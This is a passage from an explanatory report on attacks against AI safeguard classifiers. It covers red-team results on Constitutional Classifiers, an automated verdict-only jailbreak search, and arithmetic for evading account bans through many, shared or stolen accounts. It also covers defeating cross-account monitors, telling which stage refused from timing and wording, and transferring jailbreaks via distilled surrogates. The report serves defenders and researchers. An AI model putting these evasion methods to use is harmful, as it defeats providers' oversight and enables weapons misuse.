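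That figure comes from multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. A copy can do well on these without matching the original's verdicts on difficult chemistry questions. The copies did worse on prompts that resembled real attacks. They classified 84% to 90% of test prompts correctly and missed 15% to 27% of the malicious ones in the jailbreak set. They were also more permissive than the originals. On a toxicity scale from a separate moderation model, ChatGPT's responses to jailbreak prompts averaged 0.025, while its copy's averaged 0.201.

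A benchmark with too many easy cases can also make a copy seem closer to the original classifier than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 test requests are obviously harmless or obviously harmful, and five are borderline. A copy that matches the original on the obvious requests and guesses at random on the rest will agree with it 97.5% of the time on average, even though it can't predict how the original classifies borderline requests.

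Even a copy that agrees with the original classifier on 99% of harmful requests might not reveal the original's errors. Suppose the original wrongly passes one harmful request in 100,000. Out of 100,000 such requests, the copy would disagree with the original on about 1,000 and would wrongly pass about 1,000. If those include the one that gets past the original, the attacker has about 1,000 requests to try instead of 100,000. Otherwise, an attacker who tries only the requests the copy passes will find none that work.

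A provider should therefore be cautious about high agreement scores, whether it fears copying or wants to downplay it. The paper suggests that providers watch for probing, withhold or blur responses to suspicious queries, and keep changing their policies so that a copy goes out of date.

### What human attackers found

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a public method and private weights, and people have spent thousands of hours attacking them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on those examples. The paper includes these lists, called constitutions, and the classifiers' prompt templates, but omits some details for security.

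In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues described the architecture to them, offered up to $15,000, and usually let them resubmit after learning which answers had been detailed enough. Nobody succeeded, although one apparent success came from a software bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. This version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it too strict for ordinary use.

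Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days of the seven-day trial. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that in practice it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

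The original classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they later put a probe in front of it. The probe makes a simple calculation from activations the protected model has already produced, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

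They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Human testers found the following numbers:

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
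| Small and large exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. The system added only 3.5% as much computation as the original pair did. This is a good record, but the jailbreak counts are small. If the last system had been no better than the original pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

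The bounty program's participants may also have been poorly suited to finding the worst failures. They found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question from the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had broken every system it tried. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses.

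### A search that used only verdicts

In February 2026, the Institute published an automated attack that needed no information except whether the classifier flagged each query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) ran it against Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's input classifier on GPT-5. They then asked questions that the attack's search had not used and scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained.

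| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score after the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores in 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | |
| Average of the best scores with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | |

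The averages after the attack leave out empty responses, so including every attempt would lower them. The two companies' scores are also hard to compare because Davies and colleagues used different questions for each.

The attacker pays only once, which matters more than the low price. The resulting jailbreaks were universal, so someone who needed dozens of answers wouldn't have to repeat the search for each one. Anthropic confirmed that the jailbreak against its classifiers would have met its bounty program's standard for a universal jailbreak.

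The search used about twice as many queries as there were chats in Anthropic's public trial, and slightly fewer than human testers used on the original pair of classifiers. It saved labor, but only after its developers had finished building it.

The attack took months to build. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The Institute withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the method. The $330 is therefore what the search costs someone who already has the attack, and a newcomer would have to spend far more.

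Davies and colleagues also had two advantages that an ordinary customer would lack. They developed and ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they used a separate jailbreak, found by a person, to stop the main model from refusing. The Institute considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so the second advantage matters less than the first.

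They probably didn't test their attack against the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. They tested Anthropic's classifiers as of November 27, 2025, and Anthropic didn't begin its month-long trial of the new system on real traffic until December 1. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggested that probe-based classifiers might resist the search better.

The search has also worked against newer classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues, all at Anthropic, ran it against the company's deployed classifiers. With 25 harmful biology prompts, 92% to 100% of exchanges got past the latest classifier, depending on the model (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6). One run produced 135 different attack strings, so blocking a few of them would not have stopped the attack.

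Earlier jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy with the strings from the automated search, and Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to degrade answers when they argue that a model is safe.

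In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic also suggested training classifiers on successful attack strings and choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request. The random choice could help by making each verdict less informative. If a provider reversed 10% of verdicts at random, each would provide at most 0.53 bits of information, by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. Compared with no reversals, a search would need about twice as many queries at 10% and more than eight times as many at 30%.

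No provider would reverse verdicts like this, because it would block many harmless requests. Two similar classifiers are a more practical source of noise, since they disagree mainly about borderline requests. But Davies and colleagues did not test the search against highly random classifiers, so it's unclear how much randomness would slow it.

Keeping the weights private did not prevent any of these attacks, but it forced the attackers to send hundreds of thousands of queries to the provider they were attacking. The protection from secrecy therefore depends largely on what the provider does with those queries.

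### How many accounts a search would need

The most direct response is to close accounts that trigger the classifier too often. Davies and colleagues expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned.

Suppose the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries, and the provider closes an account as soon as it has 50 flags. The search produces 330,000 flags, so the attacker needs 330,000 / 50 = 6,600 accounts, each of which sends about 100 queries before it closes. In general, if the classifier flags a fraction f of Q queries and the provider closes each account at t flags, the attacker needs Qf / t accounts.

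The half and the 50 are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on both:

| Share of queries flagged | Closed after 10 flags | Closed after 50 flags | Closed after 500 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,600 accounts | 1,320 accounts | 132 accounts |
| 50% | 33,000 accounts | 6,600 accounts | 660 accounts |
| 90% | 59,400 accounts | 11,880 accounts | 1,188 accounts |

At $5 per account, 6,600 accounts would cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries. If each account required a $20 subscription, the total would be $132,000. This would deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded group, unless the service also checked government IDs.

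The calculation also assumes that the provider closes accounts immediately. If closing an account took an hour, and each account could send ten queries a second, each would send about 36,000 queries before it closed, and the attacker would need only 19 accounts. If the provider reviewed flags once a day, a single account could finish the search.

A provider that delays bans to avoid revealing what triggered them can still prevent most of the damage by slowing down any account that collects flags.

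Patient attackers can stay below the limit. If the provider counts only flags from the past 30 days, an account can send about 98 queries a month, drawing 49 flags, without being closed. With 1,000 such accounts, the search would take almost seven months, and the provider might have replaced the classifier by then.

Strict limits also affect honest users. At Anthropic's reported refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 100 queries a day would take about 1,000 days to collect 50 flags. But refusals are not spread evenly across users. If the classifier flagged 5% of a virologist's queries, 100 queries a day would close the account in ten days. To prevent this, the provider would need to let flags expire, have a person review the account before closing it, or give the virologist vetted access.

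Shared accounts are harder to handle. A business that runs its own chatbot on the provider's model might send a million requests a day through one account. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, ordinary customers would produce 500 flags a day, and a limit of 50 would close the account in less than three hours. The provider has to judge such an account by the share of its requests that are flagged, or require the business to send a code identifying each user.

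This makes attackers harder to detect. Someone who sent 100 queries a day through that chatbot would add about 50 flags to the usual 500, and the provider could mistake the increase for normal variation. If the attacker did the same through 100 such businesses, the search would take 66 days, and the attacker might never open an account with the provider.

Stolen accounts cause a similar problem. They have a history of ordinary use, and the attacker doesn't pay for them. Closing one also punishes its owner, so a provider may hesitate or ask the owner to prove their identity first, which slows the response when speed matters.

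### Monitoring across accounts

A provider can avoid some of these problems by comparing queries across accounts. An automated search has to send many similar queries, and 6,600 accounts taking turns with variations on one request look suspicious as a group, even if no single account does. This is why the Institute recommends batch-level monitoring, as do Davies and colleagues.

Researchers have tried to detect attacks on image classifiers by monitoring queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one method that flags accounts with many queries close to the classifier's decision boundary. An attacker can evade it by splitting queries among several accounts. The warning may also come late, because an attacker whose queries are that close to the boundary is probably near success. Another method compares each query with a database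 of all users' past queries, but a modified attack evaded that too.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested batch-level monitoring against the Institute's search. The monitor converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar queries from any user. When a group reaches five queries, a language model classifies a sample of them. If the sample looks like an attack, the monitor blocks every later query that falls into the group.

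The monitor worked well against attackers who did not account for it. On 35 harmful requests, the search succeeded 77% of the time against a classifier that judged each query separately, but never with the monitor in place. The success rate of another automated attack, PAIR, fell from 80% to 9%.

Sabolić and colleagues then adapted both attacks to the monitor, which has to group the attacker's queries together and then recognize the group as harmful. They found a way to defeat each step. The adapted attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, with up to 250,000 queries per request for the Institute's search and 9,600 for PAIR. A second monitor, which grouped queries by several features at once, also stopped the original search completely, but an adapted version succeeded 94% of the time.

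Secrecy made little difference to these results. In the main test of the attack on grouping, the attacker predicted the monitor's groupings with the same model the monitor used, and the search succeeded 97% of the time. With a different model, it succeeded 89% to 91% of the time. The attack also worked when the attacker didn't know how similar queries had to be to share a group, or how large a group had to become before the monitor examined it.

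The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the classifier alone. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, attackers deliberately raised the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocked by about five percentage points. A provider might then have to choose between refusing many of its customers and switching the monitor off.

These results probably understate what a provider could do. The monitor had no account information, such as payment details, login patterns or account age, and nobody lost an account during the attack. Sabolić and colleagues also built it from general-purpose models rather than models trained for the task. Spreading queries across many groups doesn't reduce an account's flags, so an attacker would have to defeat the monitor and the limit on flags at the same time. A provider could also use the monitor to alert staff instead of blocking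 requests, so that false alarms would do less harm.

Developers have disclosed little about their responses. The UK AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI had both developed measures against this particular attack by the time it published the results, but it doesn't describe them. In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues still described the defenses in use as mostly judging each query on its own. These defenses include Anthropic's classifiers and Google's monitor for Gemini, which both use probes to screen exchanges and pass suspicious ones to a language model. Some companies also use smaller classifiers that take a user's earlier requests into account.

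These descriptions mainly concern defenses that act in real time. Anthropic's offline monitoring has the stored records it would need to find a search spread across many accounts, but neither outside researchers nor attackers can easily find out how well it works.

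## What refusals reveal and how attacks transfer

An attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of queries gives the provider many chances to notice, but other leaks take far fewer. A refusal may show which part of the defense produced it, and a model the attacker can study in private may share the hidden target's weaknesses.

### Telling a classifier's block from the model's refusal

Suppose a defense has three stages (an input classifier, a model that may refuse, and an output classifier), and each lets through one in 100 of the variations an attacker tries. If the attacker learns only that a request failed, a single variation has to get past all three stages, which takes 100³, or a million, attempts on average if the stages fail independently. If each refusal shows which stage blocked the request, the attacker can work on one stage at a time, which takes about 300 attempts. A combination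 lock whose dials click at the right digit has the same fault. The real reduction is smaller, because a change that gets a request past one stage may make it fail at another.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that the API for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request. With OpenAI's GPT-5, an attacker could infer the component from how the system behaved over successive queries. Both companies fixed some of the weaknesses the team reported.

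A provider that removes explicit labels may still leave clues about what caused a refusal. A classifier usually returns a fixed message when it blocks something, while a model writes its own refusals. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) combined clues from wording, response times and the web server's replies, with only black-box access and no prior knowledge of the system. They detected whether a guardrail (another name for a safeguard classifier) was present with 100% accuracy. They distinguished its blocks from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98%, a measure that penalizes both missed blocks and false alarms. They could also identify the kinds of content a guardrail was meant to block. The method is intended for security testers, who, like attackers, need different techniques against a guardrail than against a model's training.

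Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, used response times alone to map filters that OpenAI had not documented in its image generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. They also found that the two systems gave different verdicts on 19 of 84 prompts. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts before generating images, which might have explained the difference, so they sent 100 of its most harmful rewritten prompts to DALL·E 2. DALL·E 3 had accepted all of these, but DALL·E 2 rejected 23. An outsider could therefore tell that OpenAI had not simply reused DALL·E 2's filter in DALL·E 3.

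### What the staged-attack study measured

McKenzie and his coauthors, from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, also tested how far attackers could get with different access. They built an open defense by putting input and output classifiers around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. Their best classifier was Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model prompted with instructions and a few examples. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of questions that concern weapons and have no plausible harmless purpose. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for being both specific and convincing.

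| Attack | What the attacker could see | Computing used to develop it | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no classifiers | Responses | Not reported | 99% |
| Standard attack, with classifiers | Responses | Not reported | 0% |
| Staged attack, with classifiers | Responses and which stage refused | 507 GPU-hours (about $1,000) | 71% |
| Transfer attack, with classifiers | A surrogate's internal scores; the target's responses | 15 GPU-hours (about $30) | 33% |

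The standard attack was not designed for layered defenses, so a company that tested only with it would have seen no attacks succeed. The staged attack's 71% success rate comes from the best of its four versions. On other models and a broader set of harmful requests, it still succeeded more than 30% of the time in the worst case. The computing costs exclude the considerable expense of trying different settings.

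The 38-percentage-point gap between the staged attack (71%) and the transfer attack (33%) does not isolate the effect of hiding which stage refused, because the attacks also differed in other ways. The staged attack searched on the target itself and used about 34 times as much computing. The transfer attack searched on a surrogate with a different underlying model and much simpler instructions, although the surrogate provided numerical scores instead of plain verdicts. A longer search might have raised the transfer attack's success rate.

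There is also reason to think 33% is too high. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising transfer attempts by checking them against the target's individual components. An attacker who sees only the final response can't do this. The researchers suggest that such an attacker could test combinations on the whole defense instead. With ten candidates for each classifier, this could take up to 100 tests rather than 20 separate checks, and a failure wouldn't show which half of the combination had failed.

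A cleaner test would run the same attack twice with the same budget, once with the stage labels and once without. Until somebody does this, the study is good evidence that each route can work, but it is weak evidence of how much the labels help the attacker.

The results may also not carry over to commercial systems. The output classifiers in the study checked only complete answers, but a provider may stream an answer, showing it to the user while the model is still writing. The classifier then has to check the answer piece by piece, and the transfer attack would not have worked against such a classifier. But with streaming, a user may see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and could piece several such fragments together.

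The guarded model had only 14 billion parameters and the best classifier 9 billion. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the team's summary, notes that production models are probably much larger and that the team, unlike Anthropic, did not generate extensive training data for its classifiers. But the test also gave the defender an advantage by letting the classifiers block 15% of harmless requests. Anthropic's best system refused 0.05% of real traffic, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the study's harmless requests included some that models often refuse by mistake.

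Transfer deserves attention even at a 33% success rate because the attacker needs to send the target only 40 queries per question. If a provider closes accounts after 50 flags, as in the earlier example, one account could send all 40 and stay open.

### Why an attack on one model works on another

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG and proposed developing attacks on open models and using them on closed ones. Transferred attacks have since had inconsistent results, especially against models with heavy safety training. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to explain when transfer works in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

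They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten responses to each. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on either list. If two models share 50 of the 100 listed prompts in every case, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

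The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Safeguards are probably similar for several reasons. Developers train on much of the same public text, and many build on the same base models. Google's ShieldGemma, an open safeguard model, is built on the same Gemma 2 model that McKenzie's team turned into a classifier using only instructions. Safeguards can also share flaws in their training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found the same kind of imbalance in two datasets used to train safety guards.

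Attacks may also seem to transfer only because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that, in a stack of seven safeguards, request difficulty accounted for 71% to 83% of the association between pairs of safeguards, depending on the statistical method. The outcomes of individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack on the undefended model, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation.

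Whatever the cause, safeguards that fail together offer less protection than a provider would get by multiplying their error rates. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.62, both miss

0.1² + 0.62 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.066,

or 6.6%. The paper therefore recommends testing the whole stack, because separate tests of its members don't measure its robustness.

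### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell and colleagues also showed that an attacker can improve transfer by distilling the target into a surrogate. They trained the surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbors in each list of 100 to about 59. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks transferred better after distillation, including attacks developed on the distilled surrogate. Differences in request difficulty can't easily explain this, since the target and the requests stayed the same.

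A provider that looks for attackers by counting flagged requests can miss distillation, because the attacker sends the target no harmful requests while preparing. A provider can also monitor for distillation itself, as Anthropic does with classifiers on Fable 5, but an attacker could still try to make the queries look like ordinary use.

It is uncertain how well this would work against the best models of 2026. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and none was closed. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed how similar the two were, which suggests that a surrogate's capacity limits how closely it can imitate the target. McKenzie and colleagues aimed their transfer attack at a defense they had built themselves. These experiments show how a leak could occur, but they don't measure the success rate against a current commercial system.

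Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model, because safety training inside it remains exposed to distillation. Separate classifiers are easier to audit and replace, but attacks can still transfer between them. In the staged-attack study, the attack transferred from classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3 to classifiers built on Google's Gemma 2.

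### The case for uniform refusals

McKenzie and colleagues advise providers to make refusals look the same whichever component produced them. They also recommend uniform timing, not making safeguard models or closely related models public, and training safeguards on private data.

Much of this advice is to hide more, but not all of it conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. A uniform refusal hides the outcome of one check, not the design of the defense, so a provider could announce the practice without weakening the defense. A login page does the same when it doesn't show whether the username or the password was wrong.

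However, honest users would no longer learn why they were refused. A toxicologist can apply for vetted access if she knows that a classifier blocked her question, or rephrase it if she knows that the model misunderstood it. Anthropic visibly switches flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model, which gives this information to both honest users and attackers.

Uniform refusals would also make it harder for auditors to tell which safeguards work. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put a guardrail in front of two open-weight models and counted which component produced each refusal. The guardrail produced 0% of refusals when the harmful content was in a part of the input it didn't check. It produced 41% to 45% when it read what the attacker sent, and 99% when the testers let it read the original request behind a disguised attack, which no deployed guardrail could do. An ordinary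 results table would describe all three tests the same way.

In another of their tests, one defended system refused all 100 harmful requests, and its guardrail produced 99 of those refusals. A second defended system refused 91 of the 100, but the model itself made all of those refusals. An auditor who could not tell the guardrail's refusals from the model's might credit the second guardrail with protection it did not provide.

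Outside researchers already depend on such distinctions. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, records a provider's blocks separately from a model's refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used flags and error codes to help identify GPT-5's refusals. GPT-4.1, an older model, produced only ordinary-language explanations for its refusals. In the first round, 103 of its 166 refusals cited the length of the text. Without that explanation, researchers could have mistaken these refusals for decisions about content.

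A provider can avoid most of this loss by recording which component refused and giving the records to auditors. According to Zhang and colleagues, whoever runs the system can separate the refusals without extra overhead. The toxicologist would still need help, so every refusal on a sensitive subject could include a standard message explaining how to apply for access.

An attacker who knows about uniform refusals will look for small differences between them. To remove differences in wording, McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the guarded model also write the classifier's refusals. But an attacker who already has a reliable way to stop the model from refusing can assume that any remaining refusal comes from a classifier. Davies and colleagues relied on such a jailbreak in their long query search. Uniform refusals would therefore probably slow down an attacker who is still trying to jailbreak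 the model, but offer little protection against one who has already succeeded.

### Uniform timing

The provider can stop response times from revealing where a request failed by running every request through all the stages, even if the input classifier has already flagged it. This would add little computing for honest traffic: at a refusal rate of 0.05%, the provider would generate at most one unnecessary answer for every 2,000 requests.

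The added delay could be a much bigger problem. If an output classifier interrupts an answer halfway, the user can see that the request got past the input classifier and the model. To hide this, the provider would have to hold back every answer until the classifier had checked all of it. If an answer takes ten seconds to write, the user would wait ten seconds for the first word. A provider might accept this delay for questions about dangerous pathogens, but probably not for an entire chatbot.

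Random delays are cheaper but weaker. Suppose an input classifier's blocks arrive 0.2 seconds sooner than the model's refusals, and the provider adds delays with a standard deviation of one second. An attacker who averages 200 responses of each kind can estimate the difference with a standard error of

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 seconds,

which is small enough to make the 0.2 seconds visible. Truly uniform timing would survive an attacker who knew about it, but it is hard to achieve. McKenzie and colleagues point out that researchers have used timing to attack even RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

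### Keeping safeguard models private

A company that uses an open safeguard model without changing it should expect attackers to find out which one it is. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes a test that identifies which of four candidate guardrails an AI agent uses, with only black-box access. The attacker can then download that guardrail and study it in private. A fully proprietary guardrail is a harder problem, according to the paper.

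Open safeguard models also did badly in the staged-attack study, even before the team designed an attack for them. The standard attack succeeded 84% of the time against a defense using Meta's Llama Guard 4, 77% against Llama Guard 3, 64% against WildGuard and 13% against ShieldGemma. These results reflect the quality of the classifiers more than their openness, since the attack never succeeded against Gemma 2, which is also open.

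McKenzie and colleagues argue that a provider should not release its safeguards, or models closely related to them, as open weights or through a public moderation service. They did not measure how much this would help. Their transfer attack used a surrogate from a different company, so keeping Gemma 2's relatives private would not have stopped it. A close relative might well have produced a success rate higher than 33%. Results from Angell and colleagues make that plausible, but they concern chat models, not safeguard classifiers.

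This secrecy would hurt small companies and researchers if they could no longer get ready-made filters. *CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of how to predict when a guardrail's verdict is wrong, used three open safeguard models as stand-ins for hidden ones. Villa and colleagues used OpenAI's public moderation service to measure how harmful their test prompts were, and complained that the secrecy around commercial image filters keeps outsiders from giving useful feedback.

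A provider can keep its production classifier private and publish a different one. This is compatible with McKenzie and colleagues' recommendation of strict separation between production filters and public models. The provider would have to check that the two classifiers are different enough by developing attacks on the public one and counting how many also work on the private one.

### Private training data

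A classifier trained on private data or built from a private base model could have different weaknesses from the surrogates available to attackers. Ordinary users would not notice the difference, but auditors could no longer examine private training data for gaps. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tested nine safety guards for a tendency to treat refusal-like wording as a sign that an answer is harmless. It could compare some guards by their training data, but the developers of four had not disclosed how their data was distributed.

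An attacker can learn from a classifier's behavior even when its training data is private. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* built cheap surrogates from queries, without needing the original training data.

Private data may not change a classifier's errors much if the classifier learns the same patterns from it as from public data. A provider can measure this by training one classifier with the private data and one without it, then testing both against the same attacks developed on public surrogates. If about as many attacks succeed against each, the private data does little to prevent transfer, and it would be hard to justify withholding it from auditors for that reason.

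## Who should be told how a defense works

A provider that hides its defense from attackers usually also hides it from honest researchers, some of whom would have reported the flaws they found. Schneier (2004) made this case in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, arguing against a US government request to keep network outage reports secret. He called public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security". He argued that before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them.

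Programmers express the same idea in the saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) discuss it in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security, but accept that hiding a design can make its flaws harder to find. Openness therefore improves security only if the extra honest people searching for flaws help more than the openness helps attackers. Security experts have mostly believed this from experience, and Park and Park set out to support it with a mathematical model.

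### Who finds a flaw first

In the model, good searchers report the flaws they find, and bad searchers exploit or sell them. Each searcher picks one system to examine and pays k only if that system is closed. The first person to find a flaw in a system wins a reward, and more skilled searchers are more likely to be first. Good and bad searchers are equally skilled, but the reward tends to be larger for bad ones, because a ransom or a sale usually pays far more than a bounty.

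Suppose winning is worth V to a searcher, who would be first with probability p₁ in the closed system and p₂ in the open one. The closed system is the better choice if

V(p₁ − p₂) > k.

A less crowded system offers a better chance of being first, but this makes up for the cost only if V is large. Bad searchers are therefore more likely to choose the closed system.

For example, suppose 80 good and 20 bad searchers, all equally skilled, divide as follows (the numbers are invented):

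| System | Good searchers | Bad searchers | Chance that a bad searcher is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Open | 60 | 5 | 8% |

Each person examining the closed system has a 1 in 35 chance of being first, compared with 1 in 65 for the open one. If it costs $1,000 to examine the closed system, the better odds justify the cost only for someone who values being first at more than about $76,000. In this example, 15 of the 20 bad searchers value it that highly, but only 20 of the 80 good ones do.

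Park and Park prove that when somebody finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be bad if the system is closed. Secrecy could still help if nobody examined the closed system, but this becomes very unlikely as the number of searchers grows. If people decide independently whether to examine a system, and five do on average, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. So with enough searchers, a bad searcher is more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one, even after allowing for the chance that nobody looks.

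If 20% of searchers are bad, an estimated six searchers are enough when winning is worth twice as much to bad searchers on average, the closed system is cheap to examine and skill makes little difference. The estimate rises to 4,303 when winning is worth only about 5% more to bad searchers, the closed system is expensive to examine and skill matters a lot. These estimates are cautious, so fewer searchers may be enough in practice.

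Some of the model's assumptions fit jailbreaks poorly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, where both the provider and attackers can read them, instead of reporting or exploiting them.

Even if a provider has published everything about a hosted defense, anyone examining it also has to pay for queries and may lose accounts. Park and Park acknowledge that their proof doesn't automatically carry over to open systems that everyone has to pay to examine, though they expect the result to hold for realistic numbers of searchers.

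The model also predicts who will find a flaw first, but not how long it will take. If secrecy delayed discovery by a year and the provider replaced the classifier every month, it might not matter who would eventually have found the flaw. Swire's case for secrecy depends on this kind of delay.

### When a report doesn't lead to a fix

The most important assumption is that a flaw gets fixed once a good searcher reports it. Park and Park don't model what happens after a discovery, but this is easy to add to the example.

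Let g be the share of good searchers among those examining a system, and let f be the share of reported flaws that the provider fixes before attackers find them. If attackers eventually find every flaw that stays open, they can use a given flaw with probability 1 − fg.

| Share of reported flaws fixed in time | Attackers' chance, closed system | Attackers' chance, open system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 8% |
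| 50% | 71% | 54% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% |

The advantage of openness is proportional to f, the fraction of reported flaws that the provider fixes. If the provider fixes only one in ten, openness has almost no advantage left, and secrecy could be better even if it delays attackers only modestly.

Providers can fix some kinds of jailbreak more often than others. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, worked with OpenAI to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

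Blocking a method of misleading a classifier is harder. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which a patch to ordinary software would not usually do. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations an attacker might try next.

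The UK AI Security Institute described its automated search against classifiers as a general algorithm rather than a "one-off, patchable attack". If a provider blocks one string the search finds, the attacker can run the search again. Anthropic acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Google has given a similar reason for not running disclosure programs for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right about different jailbreaks, since f may be close to 1 for a configuration mistake and close to 0 for a search that exploits the errors every classifier makes.

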